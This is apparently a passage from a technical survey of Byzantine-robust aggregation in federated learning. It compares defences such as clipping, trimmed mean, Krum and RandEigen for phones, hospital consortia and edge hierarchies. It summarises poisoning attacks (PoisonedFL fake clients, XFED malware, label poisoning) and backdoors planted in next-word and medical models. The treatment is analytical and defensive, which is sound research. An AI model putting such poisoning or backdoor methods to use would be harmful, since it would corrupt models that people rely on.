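The paper calls averaging "highly robust" based on these results. That description is reasonable for data poisoning, which lowered accuracy by at most two points. But model poisoning lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points, raising the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 26.6%. When explaining why untargeted attacks matter, the paper calls a smaller fall on FEMNIST, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production system, so a ten-point fall is serious by the paper's own standard.

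The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the size of the effect. Its results section starts from 82.3% on FEMNIST and reports a loss of about two points from model poisoning and five from data poisoning, which reverses which attack does more harm. The CIFAR-10 and Purchase figures are also hard to interpret, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client and 0.01% of 5,000 is half a client.

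A more basic problem is that the experiments score a model by the highest accuracy it reaches in any round. On FEMNIST, the server makes 25,000 selections (50 clients in each of 500 rounds), so if 0.01% of clients are compromised, it picks one two or three times. The paper states that under plain averaging, a single selected attacker prevents all further learning. Much of the reported accuracy may therefore come from rounds before the first attacker was selected. This measure is fair for an operator who tests every version of the model and can return to the best one, but much too favourable for one who releases the last version.

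According to the paper, averaging survives because most rounds contain no attacker. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, the chance that a round contains an attacker is only 0.5%. But the paper also says that production systems may select up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size the chance is 39%, so an attacker would be present every two or three rounds. The evidence shows that plain averaging often escapes attack when each round samples few clients, which is a much weaker property than robustness.

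### The evidence for clipping

The case for defences that need little computation is much better supported. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm clipping, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum against their own attacks and earlier ones. At the shares of compromised devices they consider realistic, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point under any of the three rules on any dataset. When they raised the compromised share to 1%, the loss stayed below one point in most settings.

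Clipping works well when attackers are this rare. If a fraction β of the sampled clients are attackers and the clipping threshold is τ, their updates can add at most βτ to the average, or 0.01τ with 1% attackers. The other rules also need only small samples. For an attacker share of 0.1%, the sample-size formula in the previous section requires only seven clients per round.

More complicated rules were not reliably better than clipping, even when a larger share of clients was compromised. With 10% compromised, attacks on FEMNIST did more damage to the trimmed mean than to clipping, and on CIFAR-10 the two rules did about equally well.

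In one longer test, the strongest model-poisoning attacks ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, but clipping lost up to five points. Clipping lets part of every false update through, so small effects can add up over time.

The paper suggests an even simpler defence against data poisoning, which is to limit how many training examples a client may use. The average honest client had about 20 examples in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10, whereas the strongest attacks gave each malicious client 20,000 and 50,000. The server cannot see how much data a client has, so the app on the phone would have to enforce the limit. That would stop someone who feeds bad data to a genuine app, but not someone who has replaced the app.

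### What robust aggregation costs the server

Shejwalkar and colleagues also object to sophisticated rules because of the computation they require. Krum and MultiKrum compare every update with every other, so n clients require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. This means 4,950 comparisons for 100 clients, 499,500 for 1,000 and about 12.5 million for 5,000. Each comparison covers all d model parameters, so the total work grows with n²d.

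The table below gives the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 without an attack. The figures for server computation mostly follow *SoK*, a joint benchmark of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), which covers 17 defences. T is the number of steps the server takes to approximate the geometric median.

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack | Server work grows with |
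|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% | nd |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% | nd |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | nd log n |
| MultiKrum | 86.2% | n²d |
| Geometric median | 84.6% | Tnd |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% | nd log n |
| Krum | 46.9% | n²d |

With no attacker present, Krum lowers accuracy by 40 points because it uses only one client's update. Clipping and the trimmed mean do not lower it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues say that MultiKrum and the trimmed mean require too much computation to use when the server samples up to 5,000 clients. This seems too strong for models small enough to train on a phone. For the trimmed mean, sorting 5,000 values takes roughly 12 times as many steps as adding them up, which a data centre can easily handle. For a model with 10 million parameters, MultiKrum's comparisons take about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, or five seconds on a processor that performs 5 × 10¹³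 operations per second.

Memory is a larger obstacle. At 32-bit precision, 5,000 such updates occupy 200 gigabytes, and a server that compares them has to store them all. With averaging or clipping, the server can add each update to a running total of 40 megabytes and then delete it. Clipping also processes each update separately, so cryptographic methods can enforce it even when the server cannot see individual updates, as a later section explains.

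Newer rules offer stronger guarantees with close to the same amount of computation as averaging. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents one called RandEigen. It belongs to a family of filters that repeatedly find the direction in which the updates spread out most and remove those that lie far out in that direction. Earlier filters needed time proportional to at least nd² to find the direction. RandEigen finds it approximately with a fast randomised method, so its total work grows only slightly faster than nd. It also stops once the spread has settled, so the operator need not know in advance how much honest updates vary.

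The benefit is an error bound that does not grow with model size. Lee and colleagues compare the error with the honest updates' standard deviation in the direction where those updates vary most. By that measure, the error of a median or trimmed mean can grow with √d, where d is the number of parameters. For 10 million parameters, √d is about 3,200. The coefficient κ used earlier does not show this growth because it compares the error with the variance summed over all directions, and that sum can also grow with d.

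In the experiments, RandEigen was about 15 times faster than the earlier filter at 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times faster above 8,000. It reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points when there was no attack. The proof requires the corrupted share to be below one twelfth (8.3%), while the experiments tested shares up to 20%. The speed comparison is with other filters of the same kind, so it does not show that RandEigen is as fast as clipping.

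A filter can also discard many honest clients. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) simulated 30 clients training a language model, some of them on text containing a hidden statistical mark. The server used RandEigen to try to filter those clients out. The model's loss rose by at most 0.34%, but about half of the clients that RandEigen removed had ordinary data.

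### Fake clients

The estimate of $25 per device assumes that the attacker needs real phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* explicitly assumes that production systems already keep fake clients out. The paper argues that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the company should improve its checks on devices before it deploys federated learning.

*MPAF* (2022) introduced the first model-poisoning attack that relies on fake clients, and noted that fake clients are much cheaper than compromised phones. An attacker can simulate many phones on one computer. Fake clients have no genuine training data, but the server sends them the current model whenever it selects them.

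Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) developed a stronger attack of this kind, PoisonedFL, in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. They observed that earlier attacks often pushed the model one way in one round and back in the next, so their effects partly cancelled. PoisonedFL keeps pushing in the same direction. It needs no knowledge of honest clients' data or the server's defence.

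The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so one client in six was fake. The server sampled 10% of clients per round. The table shows accuracy without and with the attack for four defences. One of them, FLAME, groups updates by direction, clips those it accepts and adds random noise.

| Defence | MNIST | Purchase | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 98% → 10% | 92% → 29% | 65% → 10% |
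| Trimmed mean | 98% → 11% | 92% → 46% | 65% → 10% |
| MultiKrum | 98% → 25% | 89% → 26% | 65% → 10% |
| FLAME | 97% → 11% | 88% → 72% | 62% → 20% |

Random guessing would score 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the attack made most of these models useless. Xie and colleagues tested eight defences and plain averaging on five datasets, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the attack left the model close to random guessing or worse. It also worked when honest clients had similar data. The attacks described earlier rely on differences between honest clients to avoid detection, but this one depends more on persistence.

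On CIFAR-10, fake clients equal to 5% of the genuine ones were enough to break every defence except MultiKrum and FLAME. Xie and colleagues also tested defences designed against PoisonedFL. Limiting how far the model could move in total reduced the damage but left the error high, and modified versions of the attack evaded two detectors.

These results seem to contradict those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, but the two studies mostly tested different conditions. Xie and colleagues report broken defences at 5% and above, while Shejwalkar and colleagues report small losses at 1% and below. The number of rounds also differed. With a constant clipping threshold τ, attackers who always push the same way can add at most βτ per round, or Tβτ over T rounds:

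- In the 5,000-round test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, with 0.1% of clients compromised, the total is 5τ.
- With one client in six fake and 6,000 rounds, as in the MNIST test by Xie and colleagues, the total is 1,000τ.

Honest clients pull the model back towards a good solution, so the real displacement is smaller. Still, the 200-fold difference helps explain why clipping lost only a few points in one study and failed completely in the other. It also means no single percentage is safe for clipping. An attacker with a smaller share can compensate if training runs longer, unless honest clients undo its pushes faster than it makes them. Neither study shows how well PoisonedFL would work at 0.01% or 0.1% over the very long training runs that a keyboard model might need.

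Making up 5% of a billion-phone system would still take 50 million fake clients. For an app with 100,000 users, it would take 5,000, which an attacker could plausibly simulate on rented computers if the server accepted them. Fake clients therefore matter most in medium-sized systems that let anyone join.

### Attackers who do not coordinate

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) object to attacks that use fake clients, because these clients must get past any checks the server makes. They also accept that a large coordinated botnet is expensive to run and easy to detect. They propose an attack in which malware infects genuine phones. Each phone uses only its own data and the models it receives from the server, and never contacts the other infected phones.

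Mouri and colleagues report that XFED got past eight defences on six datasets and outperformed six earlier attacks. It was less successful when the server could check updates against a small trusted dataset. They reject that defence because federated learning is supposed to keep client data off the server, but an operator could instead use public data or data from paid volunteers, if it resembled the clients' data.

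XFED weakens one part of the argument from scale, but an attacker must still get control of the phones, hide the malware and keep it compatible with the app. These tasks account for most of the difficulties that Shejwalkar and colleagues list. Mouri and colleagues cite real malware campaigns, such as Triada and Joker on Android, as evidence that silent infection is possible on a large scale. Such campaigns show that an attacker can infect many phones, but not that someone with that access would choose to spoil a keyboard's predictions.

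### Backdoors and the choice of attack

Everything above concerns untargeted attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* leaves out backdoors, so its conclusion that low-overhead defences suffice does not extend to them.

The paper's appendix cites earlier work in which simple mislabelled data planted a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although the same kind of data poisoning had no effect as an untargeted attack. It also cites a backdoor that succeeded more than 90% of the time in a model that predicts the next word, as Gboard does, although the server used plain averaging. Because a backdoor can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, the small losses that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured are weak evidence that a system is safe from backdoors. Lee and colleagues also caution that RandEigen's error bound is not a complete defence.

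An operator also needs to know that a defence works against more than the attacks its designers chose. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers usually test a new defence against only a few attacks, and study model poisoning and data poisoning separately. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity, for a total of 2,040 combinations.

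The most damaging model-poisoning attacks differed between the two datasets. On MNIST, the top three were subtle attacks that stay close to the honest updates or exploit their statistics. On CIFAR-10, the top three included two of the crudest attacks, random noise and reversed updates. A defence that withstands the strongest attack on one task may therefore fail against a simple one on another. Every client in this benchmark takes part in every round, so the results apply more directly to small groups of organisations than to systems that sample some phones each round.

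### What production systems do

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that real applications used in 2021. They cite Gboard, Apple's speech recognition for Siri, credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank and IBM's federated learning software. They also mention SafetyNet, which Android apps could then use to check whether a device was genuine and unmodified. Companies may since have changed their aggregation rules and device checks.

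Such checks, known as attestation, matter at least as much to this debate as the choice of rule. If attestation works, a simulated phone cannot join, and an attacker has to buy or hijack real ones. If it fails, the attacker's share depends mainly on how many clients it can simulate, and the limits of 0.01% and 0.1% no longer mean much. Most of the disagreement between Xie and colleagues and Shejwalkar and colleagues arises because the first group assumes that any client may join, while the second assumes that fake clients cannot.

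Even perfect attestation would not stop data poisoning, because the owner of a genuine phone can feed false data to a genuine app. But this is the weaker attack, and clipping and a limit on each client's data contained it well in the experiments. For a very large system with effective attestation, the evidence supports clipping as a sensible minimum against untargeted attacks. Plain averaging is a poor choice even there, because clipping has almost no downside and prevents a single client from ruining the model.

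### The claim about organisations

Shejwalkar and colleagues extend their argument to cross-silo learning, where it rests on contracts and professional security instead of a large population. With 50 banks or hospitals, one compromised member is already 2% of the clients, which is too few for size to protect them. To poison the model directly, an attacker would have to break into an organisation and stay there throughout training, or a member would have to cheat its partners and risk legal action. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such attacks so unlikely that they did not test them.

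They did test data poisoning by organisations' customers or patients, using 50 organisations. The malicious individuals were spread evenly over all the organisations in one version and concentrated in a few in the other. Neither version had a noticeable effect, even with plain averaging, because honest individuals or honest organisations greatly outnumbered the malicious ones.

Researchers who develop attacks partly agree. The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* acknowledges that verified institutions are harder to compromise or fake, and Mouri and colleagues call coordinated attacks on them unrealistic. But contracts do not prevent honest mistakes. A hospital can also send harmful updates if its software mislabels scans or converts measurements into the wrong units.

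## A consortium of hospitals or banks: few clients, very different data

A consortium of hospitals or banks has perhaps five to twenty members, which know one another and all take part in every round. The server therefore never draws an unlucky sample, and the minimum sample sizes for phones do not apply. But one compromised member of five is 20% of the clients, and the server has no wider population from which to draw more honest ones. The members may also serve very different patients or customers, and one may hold many times as many records as another.

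### How many members a rule needs

A robust rule tolerates a whole number of Byzantine clients, so a small group may have too few members for the rule to tolerate even one. The table shows the minimum group sizes for some standard rules. Bulyan selects a set of updates by running Krum repeatedly, then applies a trimmed mean to them.

| Rule | Members needed for one attacker | Members needed for two attackers |
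|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | 3 | 5 |
| Krum, MultiKrum | 5 | 7 |
| Bulyan | 7 | 11 |

Real consortia often fall below these limits. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, notes that the seven datasets in FLamby, a benchmark of medical data divided by institution, have between two and six members each. Bulyan is unusable in all of them. Some rules also become identical in groups this small. With four members and one assumed attacker, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the middle two, which gives the median.

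Having few clients can also make an attack look weaker than it is. The standard formula for the "a little is enough" attack calculates how far attackers can shift the average without standing out. With one attacker among four or six clients, it gives a shift of zero, so the attacker sends the average. An experimenter who reused the formula unchanged would wrongly credit the defence with stopping the attack. Malkani excluded these runs and added a version of the attack with a fixed shift.

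Federated averaging adds another problem because it weights each member's update by its number of records. A member with 40% of the records moves the average by 0.4 for every unit it adds to its update, compared with 0.2 if five members had equal weights.

A weighted median orders the values and picks the one at which the running total of the weights reaches half of the overall total. If one member holds more than half the records, the median is always that member's value. The other members then have no influence even when everyone is honest, and a breach of the largest member gives the attacker control of the whole model. The server usually has to trust the record count each member reports, so a dishonest member could also overstate its count.

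### The honest outlier

Suppose five hospitals send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 for one parameter. The 3.0 comes from a children's hospital, whose update differs because its patients do. The average is 1.4 and the median is 1.0. The median would still be 1.0 if the children's hospital had sent 1.1 or 300, so using the median discards what is unusual about its patients.

Most of the other rules give similar results. Krum selects 1.0, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end gives 1.03. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which González and colleagues recommend when clients' data differ widely, doesn't help when only one hospital is unusual. It replaces the 3.0 with 1.525, the average of that update and its three nearest neighbours, but the median of the mixed values is still 1.0.

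Centred clipping preserves more of the children's hospital's influence. It limits how far each update can be from a reference point, such as the previous round's result, and then averages the updates. With a reference of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5, the children's hospital's update counts as 1.5 and the average is 1.1.

Suppose instead that the fifth hospital treats the same kinds of patients as the others, and an intruder has sent the 3.0. The right answer is now 1.0, the average of the four honest updates, instead of 1.4. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so no rule based on distance can distinguish the two cases. This is the heterogeneity error floor again, and one unusual member in a group of five is enough to produce it.

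Differences between clients also lower the share of attackers that any method can withstand. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that this share, called the breakdown point, falls below one half under a more realistic model of heterogeneity than the constant ζ² used earlier. Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming that every participant is honest. *LEAN* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models across clients with poor connections, does this so that it need not distinguish attackers from unusual honest clients.

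To do better, the server needs information other than distance. Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting*, describe each hospital's update by six signals, including its length, its similarity to the other updates, its similarity to a reference held by the server, and an estimate of how much it contributes to the model. Such a reference could come from a trusted dataset, but *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which proposes a framework for banks and hospitals, notes that regulated institutions cannot always provide one.

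A consortium may also do better with the plain average if it mainly fears bad labels. Peng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* that the mean withstands mislabelled data better than leading robust rules when clients' data differ enough. A member that trains correctly on wrong labels cannot send an arbitrary vector, so the harm it can do to an average is limited. A robust rule protects against much worse attacks, but it discards information from honest members.

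### Attacks on three real hospital networks

Most experiments divide a standard image collection artificially among dozens of equal clients. Malkani instead used the real institutional divisions of three FLamby datasets:

- The heart disease data come from four sites: Cleveland with 41% of the training records, Hungary with 35%, a US Veterans Affairs (VA) site with 17%, and Switzerland with 6%, which is only 30 patients.
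- The breast cancer data come from six regions, the largest of which has 29% of the records. The model predicts survival, and its score is the percentage of comparable pairs of patients that it puts in the right order.
- The skin lesion images come from six centres, one of which has 53%. The score is balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common diagnoses equal weight.

Each hospital took a turn as the attacker. The attacks included wrong labels, reversed updates, random noise and small shifts within the spread of honest updates. The next table gives the scores with equal weights and no attack, even though the server still guards against one attacker.

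| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| MultiKrum | too few members | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Krum | too few members | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

On the breast cancer and skin data, every robust rule except centred clipping lost accuracy, and Krum lost a lot. Krum often chose the update from Canada, which had 40 patients, the fewest of any region in the breast cancer data. On the heart data, the median did better than plain averaging even without an attack, so discounting an unusual member is not always harmful.

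Switzerland was the honest outlier in the heart data. With equal weights, the robust rules reduced its influence to between 49% and 66% of an equal share, and the data-weighted median reduced it to zero. A large client can also be an outlier. In the skin data, the largest centre sent the most distant updates, and the median cut its influence to less than half of an equal share.

When one hospital attacked, plain averaging lost an average of 8.8 points on the breast cancer data and 9.4 on the skin data across attackers and attacks. Robust rules reduced these losses to between 1.5 and 5.5 points. On the heart data with equal weights, the robust rules made almost no difference, ending at 64.1% to 65.0% compared with 64.3% for plain averaging.

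These averages hide some severe effects on individual clients. When an attacker made a small shift within the normal spread of the heart updates, the worst-served honest hospital's score barely changed under plain averaging but fell 9.5 points under the median. With so few values, even a modest update from the attacker can change which one is in the middle.

When a hospital attacks, the model also loses that hospital's honest data. To separate this loss from the harm done by the attack itself, Malkani trained each model again without the attacking hospital. The drop from the original score to the score without that hospital measures the loss of data, and any further drop measures the attack. The results below, in percentage points, are for attacks by the largest skin centre.

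| Rule | Loss from missing data | Further loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Averaging, weighted by data | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median, equal weights | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Median, weighted by data | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Trimmed mean, equal weights | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted by data | 12.1 | 3.0 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted by data | 15.6 | 16.1 |

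The weighted median did no better than random guessing under most attacks, because the attacker held 53% of the weight. The weighted trimmed mean remained robust because it drops extreme values by number of members, not by weight, and then weights the rest. Malkani recommends either trimming before weighting in this way or using centred clipping with equal weights. Weighting members by their data is risky even when none holds a majority of the weight. When the attacker was the largest breast cancer region, which held 29% of the records, weighting raised the damage under the geometric median from 6.9 points to 14.5.

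Part of the loss from missing data depends on the aggregation rule, although Malkani treats that loss as unavoidable. When Cleveland was absent from the heart data, the median lost 19.1 points and plain averaging lost 8.2, with the same three hospitals left in both cases. Averaging weighted by the amount of data lost 1.9. The attack itself added almost no damage under the equal-weight median, but the median's total loss was still larger than that of plain averaging, at 18.8 points against 15.4.

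The experiments used simple models, such as a linear classifier on top of a fixed image network for the skin data, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to large neural networks. The breast cancer test data also contained only 32 deaths. The problems with member counts and majority weights follow from arithmetic, so they apply to any model.

### Setting the tolerated number too low or too high

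Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what happens when a rule is set to tolerate b̂ attackers but the true number, b, is different.

If b̂ is too low, training can diverge. Suppose three honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, two attackers each send −96, and the server uses a trimmed mean with b̂ = 1. The server drops one −96 and one 1.0, then averages the remaining −96, 0.9 and 1.0 to get about −31.4.

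If b̂ is too high, the rule remains safe but loses accuracy. For any rule that tolerates b̂ attackers when there are really b, Chen and colleagues proved that the robustness coefficient κ is at least

b̂/(n − b − b̂).

A case with no attackers shows why. Suppose the server sets b̂ = 2 and receives updates from ten hospitals. Eight send 0, and two children's hospitals send 1. A rule that tolerates two attackers has to return 0, because the eight might be the honest ones and they agree perfectly. But all ten are honest, so the right answer is their mean, 0.2. The squared error is 0.04 and the variance of the ten updates is 0.16, so κ is at least 0.25, or 2/(10 − 0 − 2).

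The bound for ten members rises quickly:

| Tolerated number b̂ | Minimum κ, no attackers | Minimum κ, one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Overestimating the number of attackers by one raises the minimum much more in a small group. With ten clients and one attacker, raising b̂ from 1 to 2 more than doubles the minimum. With 100 clients and ten attackers, raising b̂ from 10 to 11 increases the minimum only from 0.125 to 0.139.

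The error that remains after long training follows the same pattern. Chen and colleagues proved that the squared gradient cannot be guaranteed to fall below b̂ζ²/(n − b − b̂), and that a combination of mixing and Krum reaches this order. The upper bound on κ is 84 times the lower one, so the theory shows how the error grows with b̂ but gives little indication of its size.

The column without attackers restates a result from *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, ICML 2025), which proved that the worst-case error without an attack must increase with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate. The trimmed mean achieves exactly the minimum possible error for the number it tolerates. The median has no b̂ to set, but in a group of ten its no-attack κ is 0.67, the same as for a trimmed mean set to tolerate four attackers.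 An operator who chooses the median to avoid guessing b̂ therefore accepts the same worst-case error without an attack as a rule set for nearly the maximum protection.

Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and a trimmed mean, against attackers that sent random noise. The table gives accuracy when the classes were spread very unevenly over the clients and when they were spread almost evenly.

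| b̂ | No attackers, very uneven | No attackers, almost even | Four attackers, very uneven | Four attackers, almost even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Setting b̂ too low by even one client was disastrous, even against crude noise. Setting it too high did little harm when clients had similar data, but when their data were very uneven, the strongest setting reduced performance by 22 points when nobody attacked. A consortium whose members have very different data therefore has good reason not to choose the largest b̂ "to be safe".

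With b̂ = 4 and very uneven data, the model was more accurate with four attackers than with none. This is probably because the rule always drops eight of the 16 values for each parameter. When nobody attacks, all eight are honest, but when four clients send large random numbers, many of the dropped values are theirs, so fewer honest values are lost.

Yang and colleagues suggest a way to recover some of the lost accuracy. According to the summary in Nanjing University's *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025), the server uses a robust rule for most of training and switches to plain averaging near the end if the clients appear to be working normally. This is sensible protection against hardware faults, which tend to be easy to notice. It is riskier against an intruder, who could behave well until the switch and then send one very large update. The server should at least keep the last model trained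 with the robust rule and compare it with the final one.

### What returning members make possible

Otsuka and colleagues warn that attackers can hide small repeated pushes in the noise of clients' updates. A hospital can use momentum to average out this noise because it takes part hundreds of times, whereas many phones take part too rarely for momentum to help.

With momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

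m_t = 0.9·m_(t−1) + 0.1·g_t,

where g_t is the gradient in round t and m_t is what the client sends. If the noise in different rounds is independent, this average settles at 1/19 of the variance of a single gradient, or 23% of its standard deviation. The honest updates draw closer together, and an attacker who wants to stay among them has to make its shift about four times smaller. Clients can also reduce noise by using larger batches, which organisations with their own servers can afford more easily than phones. *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2024), an earlier paper by Yang, Shi and Li, found that noise substantially lowers the accuracy of robust methods even when all clients have the same kind of data.

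Neither method reduces the differences between hospitals' patients. If the children's hospital's gradients vary around 3.0 and the others' around 1.0, averaging over rounds removes the variation but leaves the gap, so the children's hospital stands out even more, although it is honest.

The server can also keep a history of each member's updates to detect a steady shift that is too small to notice in a single round. For example, if an attacker shifts its update by half a standard deviation of the noise in every round, averaging over 36 rounds reduces the noise to a sixth of a standard deviation, and the shift is then three times as large as the noise.

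However, an honest hospital with unusual patients also deviates steadily in one direction. A long record can separate a persistent difference from noise, but it cannot show whether the difference is malicious. A change in a member's behaviour is more informative. If a hospital sends similar updates for 200 rounds and then its updates suddenly change, the consortium has reason to check for a breach, a new scanner or a software fault. But if an attacker was present from the first round, there is no honest record to compare with.

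Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, designed a defence for long-lived clients that adjusts their weights during training. Each round has two exchanges:

1. The clients send gradients, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model.
2. The clients report their loss and gradient on the trial model.
3. The server raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with the combined direction and lowers those of clients that report a high loss. It then sets the smallest weights to zero, caps the rest, and computes the actual new model.

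In a test with ten clients, four of them malicious, the honest clients' weights soon settled and the attackers' weights stayed low. The accuracy comparisons used 200 clients, far more than a typical consortium has. Parsa and colleagues report that their method did better than existing defences, especially when clients' data differed greatly and there were many attackers. They also found that faster learning made up for much of the extra communication.

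The method can still give honest outliers too little weight. A children's hospital may have a high loss and a gradient that disagrees with the others', and each lowers its weight. The rule also always sets a minimum number of weights to zero, so if ten hospitals configure it to exclude two, it excludes two even when all ten are honest.

### Contracts, audits and intruders

A consortium's members are known and the server can authenticate each one, so an attacker cannot register large numbers of fake hospitals. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, a survey of attacks and defences, describes the Byzantine risk as particularly high where participation is uneven and authentication is loose, and a well-run consortium has neither weakness.

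Contracts deter members from cheating, and Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on this when they call direct attacks on organisations unlikely. But contracts do not deter an intruder who has broken into a hospital's network. Both the intruder and a malicious employee send updates with the hospital's genuine credentials. Identity checks therefore limit the number of attackers but do not show whether an authenticated update is malicious.

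Knowing the members makes it easier to choose b̂. Suppose each of ten members independently has a 2% chance of a breach during training. The chance of at least one breach is then 18%, of two or more 1.6%, and of three or more below 0.1%. Tolerating one attacker would be reasonable, and tolerating two would cover almost every case. The calculation fails if the members share a software supplier, because one compromised update could affect all of them at once.

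A small group can also investigate an odd update instead of discarding it. The server operator can ask the children's hospital whether its patients explain the difference, and an auditor can check the hospital's training code and labels on site. The consortium can also retrain the model leaving out one member at a time, as Malkani did. For six hospitals this takes six extra runs, and it shows how each member affects the result but not why.

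Accuracy checks can miss a backdoor, so an audit also has to cover the member's systems and data. In *Secure yet fragile*, a study of medical models that combine images and text, a compromised client could make a model trained with plain averaging respond to a hidden trigger up to 100% of the time.

Mistakenly excluding a hospital can make the model much less accurate for that hospital's patients. When Malkani left a hospital out of training and tested the model on that hospital's own patients, accuracy fell by up to 34 percentage points in the heart data and 42 in the skin data. But under the weighted median, the five smaller skin centres lost less than one point by leaving, because the largest centre already determined the model, so they had gained almost nothing by joining.

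## Devices, edge servers and a cloud: aggregating in two tiers

In a consortium, one server can easily compare every member's update. When the clients are thousands of phones, cars and sensors across a city, operators often put edge servers, for example at mobile base stations, between the devices and a central cloud server. The cloud then receives only one combined result from each edge server, so it cannot compare updates from individual devices, and each edge server can compare only the updates from its own devices.

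This changes how many malicious devices a robust rule can withstand, even if the cloud and all the edge servers are honest. A later section covers compromised edge servers.

### How training runs

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Hierarchical Federated Learning over 5G/NextG Wireless Networking*, describe the usual schedule, which extends federated averaging to two tiers:

1. The cloud sends the global model to the edge servers, and they pass it to their devices.
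2. Each device takes E training steps on its own data and returns its model to its edge server.
3. The edge server averages these models, weighted by data, and sends the result back to the same devices.
4. After G of these edge rounds, the edge servers send their models to the cloud, which averages them into a new global model.

The main benefit is less traffic to the cloud. Suppose there are 81 devices under nine edge servers and G is 10. In ten rounds, the cloud receives nine models instead of the 810 it would receive without edge servers. The devices still send 810 models, but only to a nearby server.

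The disadvantage is that the edge servers' models develop separately between cloud rounds. If districts' data differ, each model drifts towards what suits its own district. Liu and colleagues reduce this drift by using devices within range of two or more edge servers. Such a device averages the models it receives, trains the result, and sends it back to all those servers. In a simulation with 57 devices, 15 of them in overlapping areas, this made training up to twice as fast when two of the ten classes dominated each edge server's data.

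### What nesting does to the breakdown point

An average of averages, weighted by the amount of data, equals the average over all the devices, but a median of medians can differ from the overall median. Suppose nine devices in three groups send the values (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Five of the nine sent 0, so the overall median is 0. But the group medians are 1, 1 and 0, and their median is 1. Similarly, a party can win an election with a minority of the votes by narrowly winning most of the districts.

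Returning to the 81 devices, suppose that each edge server has nine of them and that all have equal amounts of data. Attackers have full control if they can set the final result to any value they like. For a median of nine values, this takes five attackers, because with four the result always stays within the range of the honest values. For an average, it takes one. The minimum number of attackers for each design follows directly:

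- With averages in both tiers, one attacker is enough.
- With an average at the edge and a median in the cloud, attackers need one device under each of five edge servers, or five in total.
- With a median at the edge and an average in the cloud, they need five devices under a single edge server.
- With medians in both tiers, they need five devices under each of five edge servers, or 25 in total.
- With one flat median over all 81 devices, they need 41.

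Two medians therefore fail when attackers control 25 of 81 devices, or 31%, and are optimally placed. With 2k + 1 edge servers and 2k + 1 devices per server, attackers need (k + 1)² of the (2k + 1)² devices. This share is 44% for three groups of three, 31% for nine groups of nine and 25.5% for 101 groups of 101, and it approaches one quarter as k grows. A third tier of medians would lower the limit to one eighth. In general, if the edge rule fails at a share α and the cloud rule at a share γ, the combination can fail at αγ.

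### Where the attackers are

These minimums assume that the attackers choose their positions perfectly. If they are badly placed, two tiers of medians can withstand far more of them. Attackers could control every device under four edge servers and four of the nine devices under each of the others, a total of 56 devices (69%), and still not have full control. A flat median fails at 41 attackers wherever they are.

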